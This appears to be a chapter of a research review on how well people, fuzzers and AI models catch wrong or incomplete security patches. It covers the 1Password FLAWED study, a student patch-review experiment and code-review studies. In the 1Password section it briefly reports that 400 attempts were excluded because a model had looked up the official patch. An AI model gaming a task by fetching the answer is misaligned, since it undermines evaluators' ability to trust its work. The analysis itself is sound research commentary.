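Some of this work can be automated. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, 349 patches from Codex and the specialised agent stopped the proof of concept and passed the project's tests. The researchers then fuzzed each patched program for 12 hours, starting from the proof of concept, and 44 patches (13%) failed. Human raters classed 57 of the other 305 (19%) as symptom fixes. Fuzzing therefore caught a little under half of the 101 wrong patches found. The real share is uncertain, because fuzzing occasionally triggers an unrelated bug and the raters looked for symptom fixes, not changed behaviour.

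In the picture program, fuzzing exposes the symptom fix more easily than the partial fix. Reducing the proof of concept's `count` by one defeats the symptom fix, and fuzzers try small changes like that early. To defeat the partial fix, the fuzzer has to produce a tile table with suitable numbers. If it picked `count` and `size` at random, in a file with about 4,000 bytes of data, roughly one pair in a trillion would cause an illegal write. If the reviewer adds a tile file with the proof of concept's numbers to the starting inputs, the patch fails on the first run. Fuzzing saves a lot of labour, but it works better when someone has already listed the routes to the bug.

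Testing a patch against several different exploits is stricter than testing it against one. Iranmanesh and colleagues count a vulnerability as fixed only if the patch blocks every exploit that the official fix blocks. They assembled eight exploits for a flaw in plexus-utils but only one for a flaw in the image library libjpeg-turbo, so their test is much stricter for some flaws than for others.

Teams also use AI models as reviewers. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could run code and write tests, but they couldn't see the official fix. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort. Across all reviews, the models rejected wrong patches 41% of the time (205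 of 495) and correct patches 9% of the time (27 of 315). Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

These were ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. If the rates carried over to security fixes and one fix in five was wrong, the AI's approval would lower the chance that a fix was wrong only from 20% to about 14%. A rejection would be a good reason to look closely, since most of the models' rejections of wrong patches named the real defect. Yang and colleagues are more pessimistic about security and cite a 2024 study in which leading models often couldn't tell a vulnerable function from its patched version, though those models are now old.

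### Grading with the correct fix in view

In most research on wrong fixes, graders have a fix already believed to be correct, which working reviewers lack. The experts who checked patches from the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, had the organisers' data on the planted flaws. A grader can compare a patch with the reference and judge whether each difference matters, while a reviewer without one has to work out what the patch should have done.

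SecProbe uses the easier kind of expert check. Luo and colleagues took one patch for each of their 353 programs and had GPT-5.6 Luna score it twice from 0 to 100, given the reference fix and the test results. When the two scores differed by more than 20 points, a security expert decided, using the reference fix, the test results and both AI explanations. This happened for 41 patches, and the expert judged 29 (71%) incomplete. Since the expert reviewed only patches whose two scores differed widely, 71% isn't an error rate for AI patches in general.

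Luo and colleagues also report that an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. They don't explain how they chose the 100, but these are probably all the patches that passed, since they list 253 failed attempts out of 353. The patches probably came from their best agent, which ran the Chinese model GLM-5.3, because its pass rate was 28.33%, the same as 100 out of 353.

It is less clear how many of the 100 patches an expert read. If the expert read only the 41 disputed patches, the 8 are among the 29, and no expert checked the passing patches on which the AI judges agreed, so 8% is a minimum. If the expert read all 100, 8% is a fair estimate of what got past unusually thorough tests, with at least 64 hidden test cases per program. Either way, the study treats the expert's verdict as correct, so it can't show how often an expert misses a wrong fix.

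Reviewers can also learn things from the reference that they might never work out themselves. Luo and colleagues count one patch as a failure because it accepted whole numbers up to 2^63, while their reference stops at 2^31. The larger limit isn't obviously dangerous, so a reviewer without the reference would have to find the intended limit in the program's requirements.

References can be wrong or too strict as well. Shen, Zhang and Wang took their labels from tests derived from Django's official fixes, then rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. Eight patches had failed only because a test was broken or required a detail, such as a particular helper name, that was not in the bug report. Three had passed although they mishandled an input that the official fix handles. Even after the recheck, for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the failing test may check for something the bug report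 does not require, so some of the errors counted as missed were arguably not errors.

### The 1Password study

The most widely quoted figures on AI security fixes come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, published in August 2026 and updated in October. The researchers chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in well-known software, including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome, whose official fixes changed several files, functions or routes. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 each produced 540 patches per vulnerability, 6,480 in all. The prompts varied, and some deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the official patch.

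Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without other harm, 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour, and 53.9% left it open, added a new vulnerability or did both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, for example, attackers could run their own text as code. Both models often just escaped certain characters in that text, marking them as ordinary text, but a sound fix would have replaced the component that ran it. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, a summary page, puts the share of robust fixes at 17%.

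AI models graded most of the patches in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet that the figures come from. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the results average the two grades. The official fix served as the baseline, and people reviewed cases where the models disagreed.

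The harshest criticism came from *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a post on Davi Ottenheimer's blog, flyingpenguin. The post is a polemic that accuses the company of deceiving the public for profit, but its technical points cite specific sections of the paper. According to Ottenheimer, the automatic grade matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. There were five possible grades, so some mismatches may have been between two kinds of failure, which would leave the headline figures unchanged, but others clearly mattered.

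The clearest case is the Linux kernel flaw known as Copy Fail. The maintainers' official fix contained an off-by-one error (a count that is wrong by one), which they corrected one commit later. The graders received the first version as the correct answer. By Ottenheimer's account, 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches contained the same error, and the graders caught 14 and 10 of them, or about 10% overall. The researchers found the other 224 by comparing the code with the corrected official fix. Counting them would raise the reported share of patches that add a vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.

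He also points to the Chrome flaw, a *use-after-free*, in which the program keeps using memory it has already given back. About 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved this flaw to another part of the code, and the graders marked many of them clean. Both errors make the AI patches look better than they are, so on this evidence 26.0% is too high for the conditions that 1Password tested.

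Other critics argue that those conditions were unfair to the models. Wheeler summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings. In that review, 86% of the patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit. At most 86% were therefore correct, since a correct fix must at least block the known exploit. 1Password accepts in its updated post that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

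The effect of even good guidance is uncertain. 1Password reports 31% clean fixes with carefully checked guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. Ottenheimer quotes 65.0% and 15.2% from the paper, perhaps because the higher figure covers different prompts or outcomes. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also finds arithmetic errors, a faulty diagram and thin references. Few of the people involved are independent. Trail of Bits worked with OpenAI on a patching project whose patches the paper criticises. Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee, notes that it was also the most recent former employer of all three 1Password researchers.

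The study is better evidence about graders than about AI security fixes, so I would not use 26% as an estimate of how often those fixes are correct. Two strong models, given the official fix, missed nine in ten copies of one bug because the official fix contained it too. A human grader who trusted the same reference could easily have made the same mistake.

### How far experts agree

Qualified people often disagree when they judge the same fix. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, the raters were relatively junior specialists: eight graduate students in software security, each with more than a year of vulnerability research. Three of them judged each patch separately, without knowing which tool had written it. They could consult the developers' fix but didn't treat it as ground truth.

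Pairs of raters agreed on whether a patch fixed the root cause 81% of the time for Codex's patches and 86% of the time for the specialised agent's. Since the question was yes-or-no, this means the three raters split two to one on roughly a quarter of the patches, and a single rater would have differed from the majority on about one in twelve.

Some of the agreement is due to chance. Two people who each call 80% of patches correct at random will agree 68% of the time. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.57 and 0.62. The researchers attribute these modest values to the sample, in which most patches were correct. That is a fair point about the statistic, but reviewers also see mostly correct patches at work. If four fixes in twenty are wrong, someone who accepts all twenty is right 80% of the time but detects none of the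 wrong ones, so high agreement can hide poor detection.

Agreement was lower on subjective questions. Two raters agreed 68% of the time on which of two patches was better, and 74% of the time on whether the specialised agent's patches contained unrelated changes.

### Incomplete fixes written by people

Reviewers who reject an AI fix usually want a person to write a better one, but people also write wrong fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which 7% of security fixes were incomplete. That figure is probably a minimum, because it can only include gaps that somebody noticed.

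*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch, describes fixes by open-source developers that were incomplete or introduced new flaws. The first patch for CVE-2018-7191 added a check on device names that created a new vulnerability, which a later patch had to remove. In another case, the complete fix came 18 days after the first attempt, which was already public and could have alerted attackers to the flaw. The InLong patch is one of four defective official patches in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*. Another of the four put its check in the wrong place and didn't block the known exploit.

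Ottenheimer makes a similar point about 1Password's own material. Besides the kernel error, the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own, which let a client crash the server. Somebody picked these cases because the fixes had failed, so they don't show how often people fail. They also don't show that a security specialist wrote the fix. The best available baseline is therefore 7% or more for fixes by whoever maintains the software, and nobody seems to have measured specialists separately.

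That 7% is not comparable to the one in five fixes by good AI models that close manual review found to be wrong. Researchers searched the AI patches for errors, while the gaps in the human patches mostly came to light without such a search. A fair comparison would put both sets through the same review without telling the reviewers who wrote each patch.

### Reading the patch or running it

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* calls expert review "usually reliable but labor-intensive" but doesn't measure its reliability. The best evidence for it is that raters found 57 symptom fixes after 12 hours of fuzzing had found nothing. However, raters often disagreed, which counts against the reliability of at least one person working alone. The study also can't reveal a mistake that most raters shared, because it uses their majority verdict as the standard.

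According to 1Password, Anthropic advises that verification should be "execution-grounded rather than inspection-based", with domain experts as the final reviewers for now. This means a reviewer should run the patched program against attacks and not rely on reading the change. The picture program supports this advice, since each of its three wrong patches looks reasonable when read but fails on at least one of the four test files. The double free is easy to miss when reading the code but obvious in a sanitizer report.

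The two positions are closer than they sound. The expert raters in the study ran the program and watched it crash before they judged anything, and someone still has to choose what to run. The tile file exists only because a person asked who else calls `table_alloc`, and running the program can't show whether a palette of 300 million entries is legitimate. I think Anthropic's advice is right for any objection that a reviewer can turn into an input. For other objections, such as one to a symptom fix that nobody has yet exploited, the reviewer has to argue from the rule that the patch fails to enforce.

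The same paper puts expert review at about 16 minutes per patch, but it cites a 2014 experiment on debugging with machine-made patches for that figure. The AI Cyber Challenge review took about 45 minutes per vulnerability, and at that rate one specialist can review about ten in a working day.

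## An experiment in which reviewers judged machine-made security patches

In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) tested human reviewers against an answer key that somebody else had written, which none of the studies described so far did. They showed 72 master's students 34 security patches made by repair tools and compared the students' verdicts with those of experts. They had published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, in a registered report of the same title (2022), so they couldn't pick hypotheses to suit the results.

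### What the students did

The participants were taking a course on security experiments that the researchers taught at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Most were beginners in security; 58% had no experience detecting vulnerabilities, and 77% had no experience with security testing. About 37% had found vulnerabilities in university projects, and only 3% had done so elsewhere. They earned a small grade bonus for taking part, regardless of how well they judged the patches.

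The training on vulnerabilities lasted an hour and a half. The students learned about common types, especially injection, information disclosure and denial of service, and practised finding them in code. A week later they learned how repair tools work and installed an add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code.

The experiment was a three-hour lab session. For each vulnerability, the add-on highlighted the faulty line and showed four or five patches, each from a different tool. The researchers presented all the patches as having passed the project's tests, so that students would rely only on their own review. Students marked each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong, and then chose one to adopt. The researchers expected 20 minutes per vulnerability, or four to five minutes per patch, to be enough.

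The seven vulnerabilities came from real open-source Java projects. In three of them, an attacker could send the program into an endless loop. The others were:

- cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in someone else's browser
- path traversal, which gives access to files outside the permitted folder
- information disclosure
- unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data it shouldn't trust

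Six of the seven tools are general-purpose. ARJA, jGenProg and RSRepair-A try out changes built from code already in the program until the tests pass. TBar and Cardumen fill in templates, and jKali mostly removes or skips code. The seventh, SeqTrans, is a neural network trained on past vulnerability fixes, but none of the seven is a large language model.

### The answer key

JavaMelody, a monitoring tool for Java applications, printed a visitor's network address on a web page without encoding it, so an attacker could insert code into the page. The correct fix encodes the address before printing it. Some tools instead removed the line that prints it or made the program skip that line. That stops the attack, and the tests still pass because none of them checks that the address appears.

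The answer key calls a patch *partially correct* if it closes the vulnerability but may break something else. This differs from a partial fix, which leaves an attack route open. A *wrong* patch doesn't remove the vulnerability. Of the 34 patches, 7 were correct, 10 partially correct and 17 wrong.

The answer key uses the classification from *APR4Vul* (Bui, Paramitha and colleagues, 2023). Three researchers compared each patch with the developers' own fix. They agreed about 75% of the time at first and settled the rest by discussion. Graders can be too lenient with patches they have an interest in. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) compared toolmakers' labels with those of independent annotators and found six patches that the toolmakers had labeled correct and the annotators incorrect. Bui and colleagues had built none of the seven tools, so this bias is less of a concern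 here.

Two details of the key are more doubtful. It marks as correct three patches for an endless loop in Apache Commons Compress, a library for compressed files, but Bui and colleagues describe the tools' test-passing patches for that flaw as incorrect. The key also contains six wrong patches from SeqTrans, though Bui and colleagues report that SeqTrans produced no test-passing patch for any of those six vulnerabilities. The six patches had probably failed the tests, and a real pipeline would have discarded them before review.

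### The verdicts

The shares below come from adding up Papotti and colleagues' counts for each patch. The counts total 73 students per patch, one more than the paper reports.

| Answer key | Patches | Students said "wrong" | Students said "partially correct" | Students said "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 17 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct | 10 | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct | 7 | 56% | 22% | 22% |
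| All patches | 34 | 67% | 22% | 12% |

The paper's main finding is that wrong patches are easier to recognise than correct ones. Students recognised 67% of the wrong patches and only 22% of the correct ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Papotti and colleagues conclude that code review can filter out wrong patches effectively.

The table doesn't support that conclusion, because the students called most patches wrong, including 56% of the correct ones. Someone who assigned verdicts blindly in the same overall proportions, calling 67% of patches wrong and 12% correct, would also have recognised 67% of the wrong patches. The students showed some skill only in using the verdict "correct", which they gave to 22% of the correct patches and 10% of the wrong ones.

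A chart in the paper shows the share of wrong patches recognised as 43.33%, not 67%, but the 43.33% is probably a mistake. The chart seems to average the percentages for each vulnerability. That method reproduces the paper's figures of 24.32% for correct patches called correct and 10.89% for wrong patches called correct, but it gives 64.18% for wrong patches called wrong.

The second finding is that students didn't confuse correct patches with partially correct ones. The researchers had expected students to call both kinds correct about equally often, and tested whether the two rates were within about 25% of each other. The rates were further apart, at 22% for correct patches and 7% for partially correct ones.

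However, students used the verdict "partially correct" least often for patches that were partially correct. They also called these patches "wrong" more often than they did patches that left the vulnerability open.

One reason may be that students distrusted patches that only remove code. One student dismissed two of the JavaMelody patches because they "do nothing useful, just delete the part". Students chose to adopt jKali's patch 7% of the time it was offered, compared with 36% for SeqTrans's.

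Distrusting patches that delete code is a reasonable rule of thumb, since *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) found only two correct ones in its experiment. But the rule fails when the right fix is a deletion. Bui and colleagues' example of a vulnerability that developers fixed by removing code is the flaw in UAA, the login server of the Cloud Foundry platform. Students called the two correct patches for this flaw wrong 73% of the time, and the two wrong patches wrong 63% of the time.

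### Separating skill from suspicion

The gap between the detection rate and the false rejection rate shrinks when a reviewer rejects nearly everything or nearly nothing, even if their skill stays the same. The *sensitivity index*, d′ ("d-prime"), is designed to correct for this. It comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish a signal from noise.

The theory assumes that every patch arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. The amounts for correct patches form a bell curve, and those for wrong patches form another of the same width, centred further up the scale. The reviewer rejects every patch above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false rejection rate, but the distance between the two curves stays the same. That distance, measured in standard deviations, is d′:

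d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(25%) is −0.67. Reviewer A in the earlier example, with rates of 75% and 25%, has a d′ of 1.35, while the more suspicious B has 0.48. The coin-tosser D has a d′ of 0, and C's can't be calculated because z(100%) is infinite.

If only the verdict "wrong" counts as a rejection, the students rejected 66.7% of the wrong patches and 55.6% of the correct ones. Their d′ is 0.43 − 0.14 = 0.29. Someone with this d′ who saw one correct and one wrong patch side by side would pick out the wrong one about 58% of the time, compared with 83% for Reviewer A and 50% for guessing.

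If a verdict of "partially correct" also counts as a rejection, the students rejected 90% of the wrong patches and 78% of the correct ones, and d′ rises to 0.50. Grouping the partially correct patches with the wrong ones, since a careful reviewer should reject both, raises d′ to 0.38 under the original count and 0.58 under this stricter one. All four values suggest that the students had a real but weak ability to tell good patches from bad ones.

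The researchers' pilot study shows why d′ is useful. They first tried the experiment with 42 computer science students, 16 of whom gave usable answers. The pilot used the same vulnerabilities and tools except for SeqTrans, so 17 correct or wrong patches appeared in both rounds.

| Students | Patches | Wrong patches called wrong | Correct patches called wrong | d′ | d′, counting "partially correct" as a rejection |
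|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | All 24 correct or wrong patches | 67% | 56% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Main experiment | The 17 also in the pilot | 70% | 61% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Pilot | The same 17 | 41% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The pilot group called far fewer patches wrong and had a much lower detection rate, but its d′ was about the same or slightly higher. The paper's main finding, that wrong patches are easier to recognise than correct ones, also does not hold in the pilot, where students recognised 41% of the wrong patches and 44% of the correct ones. That finding therefore depends mainly on how suspicious the students are.

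The exact values of d′ are sensitive to individual patches because only seven were correct, and students did unusually well on one of them. They called SeqTrans's patch for JavaMelody correct 40% of the time, compared with 5% to 26% for the other six. Bui and colleagues found that this patch was identical to the developers' own fix, which was in SeqTrans's training data, so the correct patch that students recognised best was in effect written by a person. Without it, d′ falls from 0.29 to 0.15, or from 0.50 to 0.40 on the stricter count. Reclassifying the three disputed Commons Compress patches as wrong has a smaller effect, giving 0.26 and 0.41.

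### Which patches the students adopted

Students also had to pick one patch per vulnerability to adopt. The paper reports 531 adoptions, of which 281 were of wrong patches, 101 of partially correct patches and 149 of correct ones. The partially correct total should be 81, because one count is misprinted as 28 instead of 8. The counts for individual patches add up to 511 adoptions, or 73 per vulnerability, so 55% of the adopted patches were wrong.

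That figure overstates how willing students were to accept bad patches. For two vulnerabilities, in the Spring web framework and the automation server Jenkins, students had to choose a patch even though all the options were wrong. Those two vulnerabilities account for 146 of the 281 times students adopted a wrong patch. In the other 365 cases, students adopted a wrong patch 135 times (37%), a partially correct one 81 times (22%) and a correct one 149 times (41%).

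| Project | Patches on offer: correct / partially correct / wrong | Adoptions: correct / partially correct / wrong | Correct adoptions expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaMelody | 1 / 3 / 0 | 45 / 28 / 0 | 18 |
| XStream | 1 / 2 / 2 | 31 / 17 / 25 | 15 |
| Cloud Foundry UAA | 2 / 1 / 2 | 30 / 8 / 35 | 29 |
| Commons Compress | 3 / 0 / 2 | 43 / 0 / 30 | 44 |
| Commons Imaging | 0 / 4 / 1 | 0 / 28 / 45 | 0 |
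| Spring | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 73 | 0 |
| Jenkins | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 73 | 0 |

For the four vulnerabilities with at least one correct patch to choose from, students chose a correct one 51% of the time, compared with the 36% expected from random choice. They beat chance only on JavaMelody and on XStream, a library that converts Java objects to XML and back. On UAA and Commons Compress, they did almost exactly as well as chance.

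The students did worse than chance on Commons Imaging, an image library with an endless-loop flaw. Four of its five patches removed the loop but damaged other behaviour. The fifth, from SeqTrans, left the vulnerability in place, yet 45 of the 73 students chose it.

Adopting a patch in this experiment also did not necessarily mean approving it. Students adopted patches 511 times but gave the verdict "correct" only 289 times, so in at least 222 cases they adopted a patch they had not called correct. In real work they could have rejected all five patches and asked for another.

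### The "security tool" label

Until the second phase, students didn't know what kind of tool had made each patch. The researchers then truthfully told one randomly chosen group which patches came from a tool specialised in security, SeqTrans. They told the other group that a general-purpose tool was the specialised one. After that, students could keep or change their choices.

In both groups, more students adopted the patches labelled as coming from a security tool, whether or not the patches were correct. In the group with the true label, 36 switches went from one wrong patch to another and 17 from a correct patch to a wrong one. The false label produced a somewhat larger share of possible switches than the true one. The researchers had predicted that the two labels would have the same effect but couldn't confirm this with their test, so it's unclear whether the effects differ.

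Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to *authority bias*, the tendency to believe and obey figures of authority, familiar from medicine in the way patients defer to doctors. They considered whether students had used the second look to improve their answers, but rejected this explanation because so many switches left the choice no better or made it worse.

People may not be aware of such an effect. Papotti and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 9 of 103 developers named a repair tool's reputation as something that might affect their trust in its patches.

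The increase is well supported, but the data don't establish that it was a bias. The students could barely tell correct patches from wrong ones, so a hint about which tool specialises in security was probably better evidence than their own reading. Papotti and colleagues themselves had called it a natural hypothesis that specialised tools perform better, so students who reasoned the same way weren't being irrational, even though the experiment misled them.

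The set of patches also made harmful switches likely. SeqTrans had a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities, so anyone who followed the true label on the other six ended up with a wrong patch. For three vulnerabilities, no correct patch existed. The 17 switches from correct to wrong show that the label could outweigh a student's first choice, but not that it could outweigh a well-founded one, and many first choices were not patches that the student had called correct.

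The students may also have been trying to please their teachers, who ran the experiment. Giving students new information and inviting them to reconsider suggests that the information ought to matter. A third group, asked to reconsider without seeing a label, would have shown how many students change their minds anyway. Reconsidering alone probably doesn't explain the result, because it should have moved students away from the labelled tool about as often as towards it.

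In signal detection terms, a label like this lowers reviewers' threshold for accepting the labelled patches, correct or not, without changing their ability to tell correct patches from incorrect ones. This is harmless if the label reflects a real difference in quality. Knowing that a patch comes from a leading AI company's security agent may influence reviewers in the same way, but the experiment can't show whether specialists would give the label as much weight as these students did. Someone who can work out the root cause has better evidence to weigh against the label.

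### From students to specialists

Papotti and colleagues defend their use of students by citing a study in which students and professionals performed similarly when they first applied a new approach. Repair tools were new to nearly everyone, so the argument has some force for how people respond to such tools, but it is much weaker for how well they judge whether a patch is right. A professional who has fixed a dozen cross-site scripting flaws would recognise the missing encoding in JavaMelody at once, whether a person or a tool wrote the patch.

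About two in five students had detected vulnerabilities before, so the experiment could have given a little evidence on whether experience helps. The researchers checked that the two groups in the second phase had similar experience with Java, but they didn't report whether students with security experience judged patches better. The students' answers are public, so somebody could still make the comparison, though it would only show the value of experience from a few university projects.

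The tools tested were old, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers would catch bad patches today. Many of the patches were so crude that a student could reject them without understanding the vulnerability. SeqTrans learned from human fixes, and its wrong patches were more convincing. Students called them correct 14% of the time, compared with 8% for the other tools' wrong patches, and SeqTrans accounted for 140 of the 281 wrong adoptions. Current language models imitate human code far better than SeqTrans did, and they can add a fluent explanation of the fix, which none of the seven tools offered.

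The students knew that every patch was meant to close a security hole, an advantage that reviewers at work may lack. Braz and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found in an experiment that merely asking developers to review code for security makes them more likely to notice a vulnerability.

The students, however, spent only a few minutes on each patch and judged it mainly by reading. Specialists who build the program and attack it might do far better. Still, 86% of the students agreed that they had had enough time, although only 41% thought the training was sufficient.

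## Whether security knowledge improves detection

The experiment by Papotti and colleagues can't show whether security knowledge helps, because nearly all its reviewers were beginners. Other studies have varied or measured reviewers' security knowledge, but most asked them to find a vulnerability in newly written code. Reviewing a fix is a related but different task, because the reviewer already knows about one vulnerability and has to work out whether it is gone.

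Specialists reviewing code at work usually know more about attacks than developers do, have more time, and have been asked to look for security problems. A company can make that request in one sentence and can give reviewers more time by hiring more of them, but security knowledge takes years to build. If a study compares specialists doing security reviews with developers doing ordinary ones, any of these three differences could explain the results.

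### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of attention separately. They recruited 150 people online, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional development experience. Each person reviewed a 160-line Java change that let users register for a web service. The researchers told them to assume the code compiled and passed its tests.

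The change contained two vulnerabilities. After a database error, the program logged the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old function so fast that an attacker who steals the scrambled versions can quickly test huge numbers of guesses.

The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to four groups. One received ordinary instructions. The others were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of these groups also got a checklist based on one from OWASP, a web security foundation. One checklist had 22 questions, and the other had only the seven relevant to this change.

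| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with the long checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

The request alone raised detection by about 40 percentage points for each flaw. The paper's headline result, that reviewers who received the request were "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability, is an odds ratio. In the ordinary group, 8 reviewers found at least one flaw and 25 found neither, which gives odds of 0.32 to 1. In the other three groups combined, 84 found at least one and 33 found neither, which gives odds of about 2.5 to 1. The odds were eight times as high, but the share of reviewers who found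 at least one flaw only tripled, from 24% to 72%.

Neither checklist produced a significant further gain, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For MD5, the results are compatible with the short checklist causing anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 28.

Because the assignment was random, the groups should have had similar knowledge. If a company's security team has a detection rate 40 percentage points higher than its developers', the whole gap could therefore come from what each group was asked to do. Ordinary reviewers seem to pay little attention to security by default. Braz and her co-authors cite an earlier study in which only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, concerned potential security flaws.

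The request would probably help less in reviews of security fixes, because reviewers already know that security is at stake. But they may focus on the reported flaw, so asking them to look for *other* vulnerabilities might still help them notice a fix that adds one. The experiment also can't show whether the request made people flag more harmless code, because the researchers counted only the two planted flaws.

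### When a warning is not enough

An earlier experiment in the same research programme shows the limits of attention. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), had 146 people review a Java change for managing employees' holidays. There were two versions of the change:

- In one, the program pasted the employee's ID straight into a database query, so an attacker could enter a piece of a query instead of an ID. This is *SQL injection*, a standard textbook attack.
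- In the other, the program didn't check how many extra days of holiday an employee wanted to buy. An employee who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying.

The root cause in both versions is that the program uses input that it should check first. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

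| Result | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Negative number (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the ordinary review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Missed both times | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The people in the second row presumably had security knowledge but weren't looking for security problems. Those in the last row missed the flaw even though they knew there was one somewhere in about 140 lines.

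People who missed the SQL injection most often blamed a lack of knowledge. One wrote, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability." People who missed the negative number more often blamed inattention or a focus on other parts of the code. Eight said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. They arguably lacked knowledge too, because they couldn't tell which of the two defects an attacker could use.

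The second look gave people more time as well as a warning, so the warning may not explain all of the improvement. However, none of the 70 people who had missed the ordinary bug found it on the second look, so rereading alone probably did little, although the warning had also steered people away from ordinary bugs.

Someone reviewing an AI fix gets no such warning.

### Experience and training

Both experiments asked participants about their background. In the password experiment, reviewers who said they were familiar with this kind of vulnerability had nearly five times the odds of finding the logged password, after adjustment for other factors. This estimate was very imprecise, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 24. The paper correctly reports the result as not significant, but that doesn't show that familiarity has no effect. The estimates for years of professional experience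 and for Java experience were more precise, and both were close to no effect.

In a simple comparison from the holiday experiment, people who had taken a security course were more likely to find the SQL injection. After the researchers adjusted for other factors across both versions, the odds ratio for courses was only 1.3, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 4.2. A habit of thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code was a better predictor. Each step up the answer scale for this habit multiplied the odds of finding the SQL injection by 2.9, and the odds of finding the logged password in the other experiment by 2.3. The habit may reflect knowledge, attention or both.

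Almost none of the participants were specialists. The holiday experiment included one penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, and one bug bounty hunter, who does so for rewards. Two security engineers, one with five years' experience and one with two, tried out the materials for the password experiment. Both were asked to look for security issues, and both found the two flaws. The chance of two ordinary participants doing the same, given the same request, would have been at most about one in five, so this is weak evidence that specialists do better.

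Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009), in *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities*, found a much clearer effect of experience in an industry experiment. Participants judged warnings from a static analysis tool, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Average developers did no better than chance at recognising which warnings were real security threats. Experience with such tools more than doubled the number of correct answers, and experience with both the tools and security almost tripled it.

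This task resembles reviewing AI fixes more closely than most, because a person has to decide whether to believe what a machine proposes. The result suggests that reviewers benefit from knowing how the tool tends to fail as well as how attacks work. But the researchers couldn't assign experience at random, so the experienced developers may also have been better in other ways.

Other evidence on experience is mixed:

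- In a 2013 experiment that Braz, Fregnan and colleagues cite, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, which is what one would expect if reviewers differed partly in how suspicious they were.
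- Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) asked people to correct insecure code. Participants with more software development experience answered more accurately. Even so, most people got at least one answer wrong, including 96% of those who saw no warnings from an analysis tool and 67% of those who saw warnings from the better of two tools.
- Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched professional engineers do security-relevant tasks with an AI assistant, and found that how long they had been in the profession didn't reliably predict how well they handled security.

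The studies suggest that general experience is a weak predictor of who will notice a vulnerability, and that experience close to the task is a better one. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten developers and surveyed 182 people, who named lack of training and security knowledge as the main difficulty in reviewing code for security. This is their opinion about the cause, though, and the same research group's experiments show that many people miss flaws they know how to recognise.

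### What reviewers miss in a real project

Reviewers in an experiment know they are taking part in one. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) instead examined past reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's Chromebook operating system. It compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved code containing one.

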